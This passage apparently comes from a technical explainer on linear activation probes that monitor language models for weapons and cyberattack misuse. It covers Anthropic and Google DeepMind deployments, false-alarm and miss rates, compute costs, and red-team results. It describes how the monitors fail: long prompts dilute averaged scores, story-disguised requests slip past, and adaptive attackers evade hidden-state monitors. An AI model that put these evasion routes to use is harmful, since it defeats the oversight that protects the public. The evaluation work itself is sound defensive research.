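The simplest such monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a trained weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

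p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1.5, −0.5, 2) and b is −3. The total is 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 3 = 1.5, so p is 0.82. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

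A probe can give a score after every token, but a single odd token may then cause a false alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reduce this problem by averaging the totals over 16 tokens during training. If one token has a total of 6 and the other 15 have −2, the average is −1.5 and p is 0.18, whereas the odd token alone would have given 0.998.

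The training labels apply to whole conversations, so if a harmful conversation begins harmlessly, ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the early tokens low scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to eˢ, where s is the token's averaged total. A token with s = 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with s = −2, so the harmless opening has little influence.

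Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether hidden states contain information that another model would miss in the text. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts, a probe combined with a small language-model classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and did better than two language-model classifiers combined. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with those of the other classifiers, which supports using embeddings. But they chose the weights for each combination on the test data, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

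### Probes in production at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on a smaller Claude model. The system then combines their scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. It uses about a fortieth of the compute of a language-model classifier that reads every exchange.

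In a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but their results table shows a smaller gap, with 0.038% for the compute-heavy classifier and 0.073% for their version of the earlier system. The new system's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones.

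The failure comes from averaging scores across all tokens. If 100 tokens in a million are harmful and score 8, while the rest score −2, the harmful tokens raise the average only from −2 to −1.999. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that instead takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which would be 8 in this example.

The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. The harmless prompts come from coding traffic, and the long ones also contain whole code repositories. For the rewritten attacks, another model disguised each request as part of a story.

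| Monitor | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

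The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. In Kramár and colleagues' table of overall errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower error (2.0%) than a related version of the probe (2.5%), although they write that this version outperforms all the language models they tested. The best approach was to use the language model only when the probe was uncertain. One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

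The selected probe did worst on the rewritten attacks, although they were not designed to evade it. The paper calls this test "adaptive red teaming", but a model rewrote each request only once, without access to the probe's response.

A probe can also slow a system down even though its arithmetic takes little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a working system at the AI company Reflection AI. With 64 users at once, a probe that shared the model's four graphics processors reduced output by 4.8% and increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per processor then fell by about 20%.

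### Live traffic and laboratory tests

Live traffic is the best way to measure a very low false alarm rate. SAEgis had 100 clean test images for each dataset, so the lowest rate above zero that it could record was 1%, or 20 times the share of queries that Anthropic's system flagged. Real users also behave in ways that designers don't anticipate. Alfano and colleagues used the same thresholds on conversations they had generated and on ones from deployment:

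| Source of conversations | Harmful ones detected | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, strict threshold | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Deployment, strict threshold | 72.7% | 1.3% |
| Generated, looser threshold | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment, looser threshold | 92.5% | 6.9% |

The probe did worse on the deployment data in every comparison, even though its training set included similar data. But at the looser threshold, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which were also real conversations. A false positive rate therefore depends heavily on what users are doing.

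But real traffic doesn't come with correct labels, so Anthropic's 0.05% includes any real attacks that the system caught, and there is no count of those it missed. Researchers can count misses in a laboratory test because the attacks are labelled, though some labels may be wrong. When Alfano and colleagues inspected some of their probe's apparent false alarms in harmful conversations, many seemed to contain harmful content that the labelling model had not labelled as harmful.

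Paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's system, made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. None of their attacks worked on all eight. The same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 such weaknesses at the previous generation's rate, and about 1.7 at the rate for the version without a probe. These numbers are too small to establish how much the probe improved security.

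Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on recorded attacks that had already worked against the model. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so these figures don't measure how well it resists someone trying to evade it.

In published tests, informed attackers have evaded monitors that read hidden states. Google has deployed such probes, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Traffic statistics can't reveal this weakness, because the monitor doesn't flag the attacks that evade it.
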